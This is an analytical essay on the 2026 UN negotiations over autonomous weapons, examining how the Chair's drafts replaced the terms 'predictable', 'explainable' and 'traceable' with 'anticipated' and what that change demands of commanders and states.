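Since 2021 the ICRC has urged states to ban autonomous weapons if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. It did not propose adding this ban separately in August 2026, apparently because the July draft already contained much of it. Paragraph 32 of that draft prohibited using a weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. The ICRC said that paragraphs 32 and 39(c) together gave practical form to the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

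It asked instead for its other proposed ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because police and armed groups might acquire them. It also wanted to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would go further than paragraph 32 because it would cover weapons' design as well as their use. Under paragraph 32, a state could build and stockpile a munition that nobody understands, and consider only in wartime whether anyone could anticipate its effects, when a commander who is losing a battle may judge this poorly. An earlier provision against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully would have discouraged this. It included exceptions for training and countermeasures. The Chair deleted the provision on 3 September. Some delegations had rejected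 "shall" as treaty language, and the Chair thought that "should" might weaken existing obligations.

Russia and Israel consider existing law sufficient, and it does already prohibit the use of indiscriminate weapons, autonomous or not. But it does little to prevent states from stockpiling weapons that they will then be tempted to use.

The word "sufficiently" in the ICRC's wording leaves open how much explanation is enough. Requiring every output of a trained network to be traced to its cause would ban weapons that testers can show to be safe in a narrow role, while accepting a sentence about what the designers intended would ban almost nothing. The sensible standard, as with a commander's informed approval, is to know before launch what can trigger the weapon.

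### Whether "anticipated" demands less

The Utrecht and Asia Pacific delegates argued that the ability to anticipate a weapon's effects "essentially means predictability", so states could drop the word without changing the requirement. They are right about operational predictability. A duty to anticipate effects can be stricter than a demand for a predictable machine, since a munition with high technical predictability may still have unforeseeable effects over a busy port. The December wording also required people to control the effects, which predictability alone does not guarantee.

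The July draft was more demanding because it covered both how the weapon works (paragraph 39(c)) and its effects (paragraph 32). The first is closer to technical predictability. Without paragraph 39(c), a commander can sometimes meet the requirement by choosing a setting where effects are easy to predict instead of a well-understood weapon.

How much a commander needs to know about the munition's software depends on where the munition is used, as the invented figures from earlier illustrate. The 400-square-kilometre valley contains an average of 0.8 civilian transmitters that resemble the target. Suppose nobody knows how often the software mistakes them for the target, and a cautious commander assumes that it always does. If the commander sends enough munitions to attack everything the software identifies as a target, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55%.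 In a desert of the same size with an average of 0.01 look-alikes, the chance is about 1%. The commander can therefore anticipate the effects in the desert fairly well without knowing how good the software is at telling radars apart or why it errs, but would need evidence about the machine itself to do the same in the valley.

Even in the desert, someone has to know what counts as a look-alike. If the munition also attacks vehicles with a certain kind of radio, the count of 0.01 look-alikes is wrong, and so is the forecast based on it. A duty to anticipate effects therefore requires at least a basic account of what triggers the weapon, but not an explanation of each decision.

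According to the Chair's presentation in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the adopted report requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This keeps part of what "explainable" would have required. On a narrow reading, though, an anticipated effect is one that someone has already thought of. If nobody expected the munition to attack a weather radar, people could understand every anticipated effect and still miss that error. The phrase "in different circumstances" supports a broader reading, in which people must also look for conditions in which the weapon fails.

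The Chair had also softened the wording in the revised draft so that states would only have to ensure that people can understand, because it is difficult to ensure that they do. An army could meet this requirement by providing an accurate manual, even if its crews never read it, although a separate provision on training might prevent that.

Of the four properties, traceability lost the most. The Utrecht and Asia Pacific delegates considered it the least represented elsewhere in the text and proposed a sentence telling states to keep records such as operational logs. Instead, the provision on incidents became weaker. The December version required effective internal mechanisms for investigation, reporting and appropriate action. The Chair's revised draft of 3 September still required effective mechanisms but omitted their purpose, to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs. The United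 Kingdom remarked that the sentence seemed to lack an object. If a munition destroys a weather radar and itself, investigators may need the data it transmitted, and a duty to have "mechanisms" does not clearly oblige anyone to save that data.

In a complicated setting, "anticipated" therefore requires nearly as much foresight about effects as "predictable" does, but in a simple setting it requires less knowledge of the machine. After an attack has gone wrong, it requires much less than "explainable" and "traceable" do. The deletion did not repeal any law, however. Paragraph 39 of the revised draft said only that states "should" take its measures, and attackers still have a duty of reasonable foresight. Supporters of the four words mainly lost an agreed starting point for later negotiations. Ireland had asked the Group to keep the concepts in some form so that its successors could carry them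 forward.

### The review conference of November 2026

The Group recommended that the Convention's review conference endorse its report, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and doubted that more deliberation would settle anything. Russia wanted a new group for further discussion. It saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and thought each state should choose its own forms of human control. Türkiye opposed treating the Group's work as a step towards a legally binding instrument.

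Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them members of the Convention. Those 70 are about 55% of the membership, a majority but far from consensus.

The Convention's members scheduled the conference for 16 to 20 November 2026. The Group's task had been to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so its report left open whether any resulting rules would be legally binding.

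Whether the text will be legally binding is undecided, and this may affect its wording. Governments that already use "traceable" or "explainable" in their own policies might accept these words in a nonbinding text, which would commit them to little. They would probably resist the same words in a treaty unless it defined them narrowly. Supporters may therefore have to choose between stronger wording and stronger legal force, and if decisions continue to require consensus, a single state could block both.
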